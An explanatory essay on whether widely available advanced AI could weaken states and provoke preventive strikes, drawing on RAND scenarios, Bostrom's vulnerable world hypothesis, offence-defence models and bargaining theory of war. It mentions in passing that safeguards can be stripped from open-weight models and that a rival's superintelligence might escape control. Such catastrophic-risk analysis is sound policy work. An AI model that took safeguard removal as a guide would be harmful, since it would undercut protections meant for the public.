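# Widespread Access to Advanced AI, State Failure and First Strikes

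## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

"The Wild Frontier" is a future scenario in which governments cannot control who has the most capable AI systems. Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe it in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, published in July 2025 by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to perform any intellectual task that people can. In the scenario, the advanced chips behind such systems become easy to buy because export controls fail and new manufacturers catch up. The systems themselves spread because developers publish some of them, thieves copy others, or AGI turns out to be cheaper to build than expected. Armies, companies and private groups use AGI for their own ends, and the less cautious among them go on to train superintelligence, meaning AI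 that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments run short of resources as they deal with all of this at once, and power passes to "a broader set of actors".

Pavel and colleagues chose outcomes for their impact rather than their likelihood, and they do not offer this scenario as a prediction. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They began with a literature review, which they widened to statements from industry, journalists and technologists because they found so little theory on the subject. They then drafted scenarios, discussed them with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The interviewees saw early drafts, including one in which non-state actors used AGI to bring about a "neo-medieval" world of weakened states and fragmented societies. Their answers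 therefore helped to shape the Wild Frontier but are not assessments of it. The interviewers asked which draft future seemed most likely, but the published summary gives no tally. Pavel and colleagues warn that the scenarios may lean towards technical questions because most interviewees were AI experts.

The revision produced eight scenarios on two axes: how many actors develop AGI, and who gains or loses power as a result.

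| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors develop AGI** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The Wild Frontier differs from neighbouring scenarios mainly in how much AGI costs. Its key assumption is that developing and deploying AGI is "cheap and easy", so smaller actors can catch up with the leaders. In Cold War 2, the ingredients of AGI are also fairly available, but training remains so expensive that only large companies and states can pay for it, leading to a contest between the United States and China. The Wild Frontier's assumption is slightly stronger than it needs to be, because a model that cost a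 fortune to train can still reach thousands of groups if its developer gives it away or someone steals it. Those groups then only have to pay to run it.

In the Wild Frontier scenario, states are overstretched and disempowered, but none collapses or attacks out of fear of what others might do with AGI. Aggression by hostile states appears only in a list of possible disruptions. The scenario that RAND labels "War" is a different one, Mushroom Cloud Computing. In it, the United States is pulling ahead alone, and China, afraid of falling behind permanently, takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues add that the spread of AGI among many actors "would probably avoid" that scenario, though it would bring other tensions. A forecast that widespread AI will lead to failed states and first strikes therefore combines two scenarios that RAND treats separately, and it needs evidence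 that they are connected.

That longer forecast is a chain of four claims:

1. Advanced capability spreads.
2. Hostile groups can use it.
3. States lose control.
4. Threatened governments strike first.

A long chain of claims is less likely to hold than it seems. For illustration, if each of the four claims had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24 per cent. The order of events is also not entirely fixed, since a frightened government might attack because it expects to lose control, long before it has lost any.

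### How capability spreads

In practice, advanced AI spreads as a file containing a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, though running the largest models takes a rack of expensive chips.

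Developers decide how much access to give. Users of a closed model never get a copy of it, and its developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and their copy stays on their disk whatever the developer later decides. (An open-source release would normally include the training code and data too.) Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. They also find that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily than from a closed one. People can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation and doesn't require a copy of the stronger model.

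The claim that capability will spread would be wrong if the best models stayed expensive, closed and well guarded, or if governments could ration the chips. RAND's publications differ on how controllable AI is. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023) argues that AI "lacks the chokepoints" that make nuclear technology controllable, because data and computing power are so widely available. The 2025 report treats export controls on chips as a possible deciding factor in whether few or many actors build AGI. Even if capability spreads, a militia with last year's best model would have gained a great deal but would still be behind a government with this year's.

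### Who might use it

A non-state actor is a person, company, criminal group, insurgency or terrorist group acting outside a government. These actors have little in common. A large company may have more engineers and computing power than many states, but it needs working courts and power grids to make a profit. It could still strain a government without meaning to, for instance by automating jobs faster than people can find new ones. A drug cartel also wants money, and has gunmen to protect it. It may prefer officials it can bribe or frighten to having no officials. An insurgency wants to rule or break away, so it has to hold territory, feed fighters and keep some control over the local population for years. Terrorist groups try to force political change through fear and may never govern anything. A lone attacker has little money and no colleagues to share the work or inform on them. Expert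 advice from an AI could matter most to lone attackers, because it stands in for those missing colleagues.

State support for armed groups also makes it harder to separate state from non-state actors. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) places today's armed groups in insurgencies in the Sahel and Myanmar, proxy wars in Sudan and Yemen, and cartel violence in Mexico and Colombia, and notes that states often arm the groups in such conflicts. A government that supplies a militia with rifles might also supply it with AI.

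Analysts have tried to grade these actors by their means as well as their aims. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, uses six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An older RAND scale, which Zhang summarises, has five tiers of attacker who might try to steal model weights, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. A tier near the bottom covers a single skilled person with a few weeks, their own equipment and up to $10,000. AI developers are often vaguer. Of the twelve whose safety policies Zhang reviewed, one, the coding company Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others write only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced"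 actors, or do not describe an attacker at all. Vague descriptions are a problem because a test showing that a model helps a trained biologist is little evidence of how much it would help a cartel accountant.

Researchers use the word uplift for how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools otherwise available. The case for large uplift starts from the overlap between useful skills and dangerous ones. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model built for medical research or for testing computer security will often be able to help with weapons too, and that once somebody has "stolen, sold, or open-sourced" it, anyone who gets a copy has that ability as well. But a capable model does not by itself give its owner power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this point about the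 United States and China. It defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a looser definition than RAND's. Even a superpower would have to find valuable tasks that AGI performs at a better price than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to turn capability into power. An insurgency has fewer laboratories, technicians and safe buildings than a superpower. If those shortages are what hold it back, better advice will change little, and the later steps of the scenario will not follow.

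### What losing control would mean

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, police, defend and administer its territory, and it depends on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and how even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces. State failure occurs when a government loses control of much of its territory or can no longer carry out its basic functions. A shopkeeper in a failed state might find that nobody comes when she calls the police, the court has closed, and a local commander's men collect a toll on the road to market.

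Overstretch is a much milder condition. A government that fights off cyberattacks every week, and has put off half its other work to do so, is overstretched, but it still collects taxes and runs its courts. A state can also stay weak for generations and collapse outright along the way, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a standard example. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to score the power of states and societies over time, and its final scores are about 3.2 for the Congolese state and 5.7 for Colombia's. The scores are rough, but they represent state power as a matter of degree. They are also a reason to be careful about cause and effect, since a country may be full of armed groups because its government was weak to begin with.

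Whether new attackers would push a state from strain into failure depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend. Police forces, banks and hospitals can get AI too, and a tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Bengio and colleagues regard the overall balance as uncertain. RAND's table also includes a scenario with a better outcome, Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, in which several countries develop AGI, defence keeps pace with attack, and widespread use makes society harder to hurt. That outcome depends on the United States and its allies keeping chips and data from their adversaries, so the scenario differs from the Wild Frontier in more than the offence-defence balance.

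AI could even increase state capacity. Pavel and colleagues imagine authoritarian governments using it to watch their citizens, pick out dissidents and replace low-skilled workers. A ruler who could use machines as clerks and soldiers would depend less on the people who now do those jobs. The claim that states lose control fails if governments gain at least as much from AI as their enemies do, or if they can keep functioning despite repeated damage, so deaths and blackouts alone would not establish it.

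### What counts as a first strike

A first strike is any attack that opens hostilities. Strategists call it preemptive if the attacker believes the other side is about to attack, and preventive if the attacker acts earlier, to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous. The usual textbook example of a preemptive strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai. The usual example of a preventive strike is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

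Even specialists use the terms loosely. RAND's *Striking First*, on American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, groups preemptive and preventive attacks together as "first-strike strategies". *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, by Pavel and colleagues, uses "preemptive military action" for an attack by a China that fears permanent decline, which is a preventive motive. It uses the same word for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which it explains by Japan's refusal to accept a declining position. The distinction matters because preemption requires evidence that an attack is coming, while prevention requires only a belief about the future, such as what AGI will do, and that belief may be wrong.

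A disarming first strike aims to destroy the other side's means of retaliation. Nuclear states guard against one with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. Rivals who would both prefer peace may still fight because of a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later gain the power and the motive to break it. The claim that threatened governments strike first would fail if retaliation deterred them, if they could reach an agreement both sides trusted, or if an attack had nothing useful to hit. For example, bombing a data centre would not remove an AI model that strangers had already copied onto thousands of disks.

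A multipolar world has several powers of comparable strength, whereas a bipolar world has two. Pavel and colleagues use "multipolar" for AGI development spread across the United States, Europe, China and Japan. A world with thousands of capable groups has different dangers. A handful of rival powers know who the others are, can watch one another's data centres, and have cities and armies to lose. To the extent that the treaty in RAND's Corked Bottle works, it does so because AGI remains hard to build and only a few signatories are needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise separates the risk of great-power conflict from the risk that widely available AI hackers and virologists will help rogue actors cause a catastrophe.

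RAND draws two comparisons for the Wild Frontier, only the first of which is limited to states. The first is with the fear in the 1960s that many more countries would soon build nuclear weapons. Other states could threaten or bargain with those countries. The second is with cyber operations, where governments, gangs and individuals can all do harm. This comparison fits a world of thousands of groups much better. In that world, a government may not know who attacked it, let alone who is about to.

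## Theory: how widely shared destructive power could weaken states

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force within its territory. In practice, muggers and gangs also use force, but a working government has far more organised force than any rival. Organised force is expensive because an army needs recruits, wages, weapons, food and officers to coordinate thousands of people. A government spreads those costs over millions of taxpayers. Rebels have to meet them in secret and without a tax base, and any new recruit may be an informer. As long as serious violence requires a lot of people, most of those who want to bring down a government never come close.

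Technology can change these costs. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite an argument that factory employment made mass movements more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people more leverage over autocrats. They add that many observers credit the internet with a similar effect during the Arab Spring. In both cases it became easier to gather a crowd. Advanced AI might instead reduce the number of people a plot needs, which would leave fewer potential informers. But governments can use the same AI to cut their own costs. Widely available AI therefore weakens a state only if it helps the state's enemies more than the state, or if it makes possible some kind of violence that a government's greater resources do little to counter.

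### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the 1930s of this imagined world, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easier method and tries to keep it secret. But he cannot warn colleagues off the research without telling them why, and others will discover it anyway. Governments could close physics departments or confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden supplies. Sooner or later, people start destroying cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happens.

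Bostrom sketches two endings to this "easy nukes" story. In the one he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and governments enforce the ban on materials with paid informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, law and order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until hardly anyone is left who could build another. States fail only in the pessimistic ending, though they survive the optimistic one as police states.

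In his wider argument, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). He hypothesises that the urn also holds at least one black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. "By default" means as long as the world stays in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

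Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, of which easy nukes is Type-1. In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), a few powerful actors can do the damage and have strong reasons to, for example because missile submarines have become easy to track and whoever attacks first will survive. In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), a great many people each do something slightly harmful because it pays. In "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), people try something that looks safe but proves disastrous, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Like the RAND scenarios, these types separate state failure from first strikes. Bostrom does not argue that easy nukes would lead to safe first strike, which could arise even if only large, advanced states can build the weapons.

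A weapon that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably escape destruction, although a rich terrorist group would be much more dangerous than it is now. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The danger from AI therefore depends on which weapons it can help with, as well as how many people get that help. Bostrom also notes that many states already struggle to subdue organised crime, and that an invention that let criminal businesses grow much larger, or do much more harm, might be containable only with unprecedented surveillance.

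Bostrom's general remedies are much stronger global governance and what he calls preventive policing. In the most extreme version of this policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

### Objections to the hypothesis

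Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. It would be very hard to refute because it sets no date by which the black ball must appear, so a believer can always say that it is still in the urn. The absence of such a disaster so far is some evidence against the hypothesis, since one that killed 15 per cent of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses. Bostrom attributes this absence to luck. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in the blog post *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

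One objection is that defenders also react. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whose argument *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises, points to computer security and biology, where attackers and defenders have both become far more capable over the past century but the balance between them has not moved much. A reader commenting on *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, a LessWrong post, suggests why: when attacks get easier, defenders spend more, provided that what they are protecting is worth the expense and they have the time and skill to respond. This seems right for most technologies people have invented, but Bostrom chose the example of easy nukes because those conditions fail there. No city can afford a defence against a bomb that anyone can make from household goods. For AI, the objection is strongest where damage arrives gradually and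 defenders can learn from it, and weakest for something like a pandemic, where the first successful attack might be a catastrophe.

Other critics accept the danger but oppose mass surveillance as the remedy. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes worldwide surveillance partly because it would make totalitarianism more likely, including a form that might never end. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also objects to mass surveillance, though its author concedes in the discussion of that post that Bostrom presents his argument only as one reason in favour, for readers to weigh against others. Bostrom says that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and he gives no overall verdict. A government harsh enough to run such a system might also create more of the people the system was meant to catch.

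### What happens when many people have access

The easy-nukes argument is that if enough people have a weapon, somebody will use it. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this depends on motives and defences.

Suppose N actors have access to some dangerous capability. Each has a probability p of attempting an attack in a given year, and each attempt has a probability s of success. The chance that a particular actor succeeds is ps, and the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − ps)^N. When ps is small, the chance of at least one success is very close to 1 − exp(−Nps). Let p be 0.0001, so that one actor in 10,000 makes an attempt each year, and let s be 0.1, so that one attempt in ten works. The right-hand column shows the results if better defences make s a thousand times smaller.

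| Actors with access | Yearly chance of at least one success, s = 0.1 | Yearly chance, s = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |

With the weaker defences, a million actors make about 100 attempts a year, and ten succeed. With the stronger defences, a million actors are about as dangerous as 1,000 were with the weaker ones.

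The calculation assumes that all the actors have the same motives, which exaggerates the danger. Most people who download a capable model want help with code, homework or a business. Ten groups that went to great trouble to get a weapon are likely to want to use it, but the average user becomes less dangerous as access widens, so p should fall as N rises. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. If one in a million made an attempt each year, a million users would make about one attempt a year, and the yearly chance of a success would be about 10 per cent. That is still alarming if success means a destroyed city. If all eight billion people had access, there would be 8,000 attempts a year at the same rate.

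With that many actors, small improvements in people's motives hardly reduce the risk. For a million actors and the original figures, halving p would lower the yearly chance of a success only from 99.995 to about 99.3 per cent. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be and so how few attackers could devastate civilisation with it.

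The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers copy one another. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give many other people the idea. A shared technique could let hundreds of attempts succeed in the same month, and a single software patch could then block all further attempts that use it. For a given average number of successes, this clustering makes both a year with no successes and a disastrous year more likely. Finally, the formula counts successes without measuring damage, so it treats ten engineered plagues the same as ten ransomware attacks on small firms, which a government could easily withstand each year.

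### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Cutting the success rate a thousandfold would be difficult if attackers were improving with the same tools. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides invest more. They treat an attacker's expected success as a function of the attacker's and defender's investments, and increase both in proportion. In their models of invasions and of software flaws, growing investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

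In the software model, a system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random, and the defender patches whatever it finds. On average, this leaves the attacker with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. As a tool for finding software flaws improves, it could therefore increase the danger at first and later protect against attacks, even if both sides always have the same version.

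Invasions follow the same pattern. A small army cannot hold a whole border, so the attacker masses troops opposite a gap. Once defenders can man the entire line, the attacker has to beat troops who have the advantage of cover. By an old military rule of thumb, this takes three attackers for every defender. The French built the Maginot Line along only part of their eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

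This turn towards defence depends on a few conditions. The defender must eventually be able to protect every point fully, and full protection of a point must stop attacks there. Until then, there must be gaps that an attacker can use. The overall attack must also fail if it fails everywhere, and do real harm if it succeeds anywhere. Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions, because a ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors without some of them hitting one another. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor stops its target nine times in ten, about one missile gets through from a salvo of ten and about ten from a salvo of a hundred. Drone swarms might be easier to stop, since defensive drones can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. They leave pathogens and terrorism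 to later work. With a pathogen, the points to protect are people, so full coverage would mean shielding nearly everyone.

Each of these models has a single attacker. Partial protection looks much worse when there are many. Suppose the defender has found nine of the ten flaws, and a thousand groups each find just one at random. At least one group will almost certainly find the flaw that the defender missed. A defender who found all ten would stop any number of groups, but the basic model leaves out the new flaws that real software gains with every update. A patch also protects a computer only once somebody installs it, which may happen overnight at a bank but take months at a provincial hospital.

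Specialists disagree about which side AI helps more in cyber conflict. According to CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to secure everything. *Deception and Detection*, published in *International Security*, argues that defenders gain more from AI, because attacks need creative deception, which AI models are poor at, while defence needs pattern recognition, which they excel at. That argument gets weaker as models get better at deception. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more if they keep up with new flaws and tactics, but that this is far from guaranteed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine published arguments for an offensive advantage, nine for a defensive one, and 48 others about the character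 of cyber conflict. It concluded that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. That is the safest reading of this literature, so nobody can assume a high or a low value of s for every kind of attack.

### States that are too weak or too strong

Bullock and colleagues examine how AGI could change the balance between a state and its society. They define AGI as a system that matches or beats 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They use a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and hold each other in check. The absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services, lies on one side of the corridor, and the despotic Leviathan, a state nobody can restrain, lies on the other. Bullock and colleagues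 think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

Governments can regulate only activity they can observe, and AGI could help people build financial structures, false identities and private channels that officials cannot follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also create more activity than any agency could check. Groups could use AGI to organise insurgencies or manipulate elections. But governments could use the same technology to monitor every street camera constantly and punish every minor offence, and it could let a few people at the top control whole agencies. Digital money has already both strengthened and weakened government oversight. Electronic payments made economic activity easier for governments to see and helped shrink the black market in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options.

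Bullock and colleagues expect the state to lose legitimacy and capacity if AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments. Bullock's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* warns that bad actors will outmaneuver a government that adopts AGI too slowly, but that adopting it too fast, with too few safeguards, invites surveillance and other abuses. Governments also have to use their systems well. In a field study that Bullock and colleagues describe, a model correctly picked out fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings and followed them up late and inconsistently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that, by default, slower governments will break up or shrink to a few core tasks. Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors,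 works at that foundation, so the essay is not independent support.

This account is plausible, but it does not estimate how likely either outcome is. It also assumes that a whole government adopts technology at one speed. A security service might have excellent AI while the health ministry still uses paper files, which would make the same state despotic in its policing and absent in health care. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, since a series of attacks that an absent state failed to stop would build strong support for mass surveillance.

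### From attacks to state failure

Bostrom moves from attacks to the collapse of order in a couple of sentences, which is justified because the weapon he describes is so powerful. Weaker weapons would take longer to cause collapse, and would probably damage the state's finances first. If criminals disabled a port's customs computers every few weeks, and its cranes were within range of cheap drones, shipping companies would move their business elsewhere. The government would lose customs duties and then the taxes that dockworkers and hauliers used to pay, just as its repair bills were rising. It would pay the police late, and some of them would take second jobs.

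Firms that can afford it buy their own protection. This need not be a sign of state failure, because rich and stable countries also have many private guards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* points out that liberal democracies already leave a good deal of surveillance and social regulation to private bodies, for example through workplace rules and credit scores. Private security becomes dangerous when people who pay for it see no reason to pay taxes as well, or when the guards start collecting money for themselves. Poorer districts are then left without police or private guards.

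A government that cannot protect people also finds it harder to get their obedience. *Lev-AI-athan*, an essay applying Thomas Hobbes to AI, explains that the legitimacy of Hobbes's sovereign rested less on virtue than on success in restraining violence. People who no longer believe their government can do this are less likely to report a bomb-maker or file an honest tax return. AI could also damage legitimacy without any attacks, so a state might fail for reasons that have little to do with terrorists or criminals. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that large job losses from AGI could cause unrest and erode trust in democratic institutions. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores what he calls a tail risk, in which AGI concentrates the global economy so much that democratic institutions break.

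In the final stage, soldiers and police defect. Each has to guess what the others will do, because it is dangerous both to stay loyal to a government that is about to fall and to desert one that survives. A force can therefore hold together through years of missed wages and then dissolve in a week. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would instead have to worry about who controls the machines.

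Governments can interrupt this process at every stage. They can borrow, ask allies for help, raise emergency taxes or deploy the army at the docks, and an outside attack often makes people rally to their government. Bullock and colleagues describe how democracies in the early twentieth century successfully adapted to mass movements by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining, which somewhat weakened their revolutionary rivals. Attacks could lead to state failure in this way, but estimating how often governments fail to stop the process requires data on states that have failed.

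### Why states might keep their lead

Most governments have far more money and soldiers than any armed group on their territory, and the richer ones can buy far more computing power. If a militia and an army use the same AI model, the army can run many more copies of it and has the laboratories, aircraft and trained staff to act on the model's advice. A government can also tap telephones, freeze bank accounts and order companies to cooperate. AI makes much of this work cheaper. In 2023 the United States government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, including fraud detection, computer security and the analysis of crime patterns. Most of these uses only supplied data or supported human decisions. Agents that could carry out whole tasks on their own would help governments much more, and Bullock and colleagues expect them to be faster, cheaper and more consistent than human officials.

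These advantages help states most against insurgencies, which have to run the territory they hold while a larger, better-equipped force attacks them. They help much less against someone who only wants to destroy, since more tanks can't stop a pathogen. Widely available AI could therefore cause more disasters without bringing down many states.

The size of this lead also varies widely between states. The United States and China can buy almost any AI system, but the government of a fragile state may have to rent its AI from the same foreign companies that serve everyone else in the country. Its officials may be slower to learn the tools than the people they are trying to police, and its advantage over a rich cartel could be small.

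## Theory: when a threatened government would strike first

A government that expects to become weaker relative to an enemy can negotiate, wait, or fight while it still has the advantage. Most theories of this choice concern two states, and most attempts to apply them to AI concern the United States and China. The theories are also useful for analyzing a world with thousands of capable groups, because they describe the conditions under which attacking early is better than negotiating or waiting.

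### Why governments fight wars that both sides would rather avoid

War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that agree on who would probably win could both gain by dividing what they are disputing accordingly instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states want a prize worth 1, the stronger has a 0.7 chance of winning it in a war, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger state and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker one. Any split that gives the stronger state more than 0.6 and less than 0.8 would leave both better off than war.

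One of Fearon's answers is that governments know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do, and have reasons to bluff. Another is the commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is bluffing or misinformed.

An example with two periods shows how. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. A war in the first period settles who holds the prize in both. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later. If it attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period. Suppose the rising state can make a final offer in the second period. It needs to offer only what the declining state would get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most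 1.2 to the declining state, so it attacks.

Both states would do better if the rising one could bind itself to hand over 0.35 in the second period. The declining state would then get 1.35 from peace, and the rising state would get 0.65 instead of the 0.5 it can expect from war now. But the declining state knows that the rising state can break its promise and keep 0.8 once it is stronger.

The declining state would not attack if the shift were smaller. If its later chance of winning were 0.5, for example, peace would be worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, more than war. With these figures, it would attack only if its later chance fell below 0.4.

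Slightly increasing the losses from war does not prevent an attack in this example, because it also makes fighting later less attractive and so lowers the offer the declining state can expect. If each side lost 0.2 by going to war, attacking would be worth 1.2 and waiting 1.1. Waiting becomes the better choice only when the loss exceeds 0.4. Nuclear retaliation would cause far greater losses than that. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an online essay, summarises a similar rule from the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, under which rational governments fight only if the losses are not overwhelming and the governments cannot reach an enforceable agreement that benefits both.

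### What leaders would have to believe about AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from a later RAND version of their study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

One variable is how much leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power. An attack is most likely if they believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

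Leaders also have to judge how well an attack would work. Destroying a data centre might delay a rival by a year or by a month, depending on how many spare chips the rival has and whether it keeps copies of its models elsewhere. They have to weigh this delay against the damage each kind of attack could bring on their own country, including through retaliation. Finally, they have to judge whether conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as a series of excessive demands once the rival is stronger. Many shifts in power pass peacefully partly because leaders don't think such a conflict is inevitable. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it around 1900 without attacking.

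Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. They judged an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This makes sense if a country that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and has better weapons. A country that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology that might prove less useful than expected.

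Uncertainty about the technology generally discourages an attack. In the two-period example, suppose leaders think that AGI will either cut their later chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3 or leave it unchanged. With the same costs, attacking is worthwhile only if they are more than 75 per cent sure of the drop. Clark therefore thinks the risk depends largely on how seriously leaders take AGI. He warns that people who advise governments could make an attack more likely by explaining how powerful AI may become.

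Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, thinks leaders' expectations matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he advises a country in the lead not to oversell what AGI will do. Companies that want investment have strong reasons to oversell it, and Mueller thinks they influence public beliefs more than the American government does. He also notes that China might not want to attack, and could instead let American companies reach AGI first, spy on them, and try to put the technology to better use.

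Opinion in China is hard to judge from outside. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American projects closely and understand them fairly accurately. It also says that influential people in China appear more sceptical than influential Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes a preventive attack less likely for now, but one startling result could end it.

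### Mutual assured AI malfunction

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both had a secure second strike, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI equivalent, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control could endanger everyone, including itself. The paper predicts that other superpowers will therefore act before the project succeeds, perhaps by secretly sabotaging the training of a model or by damaging the data centres. If every superpower expects this response, it argues, none will try to get a monopoly.

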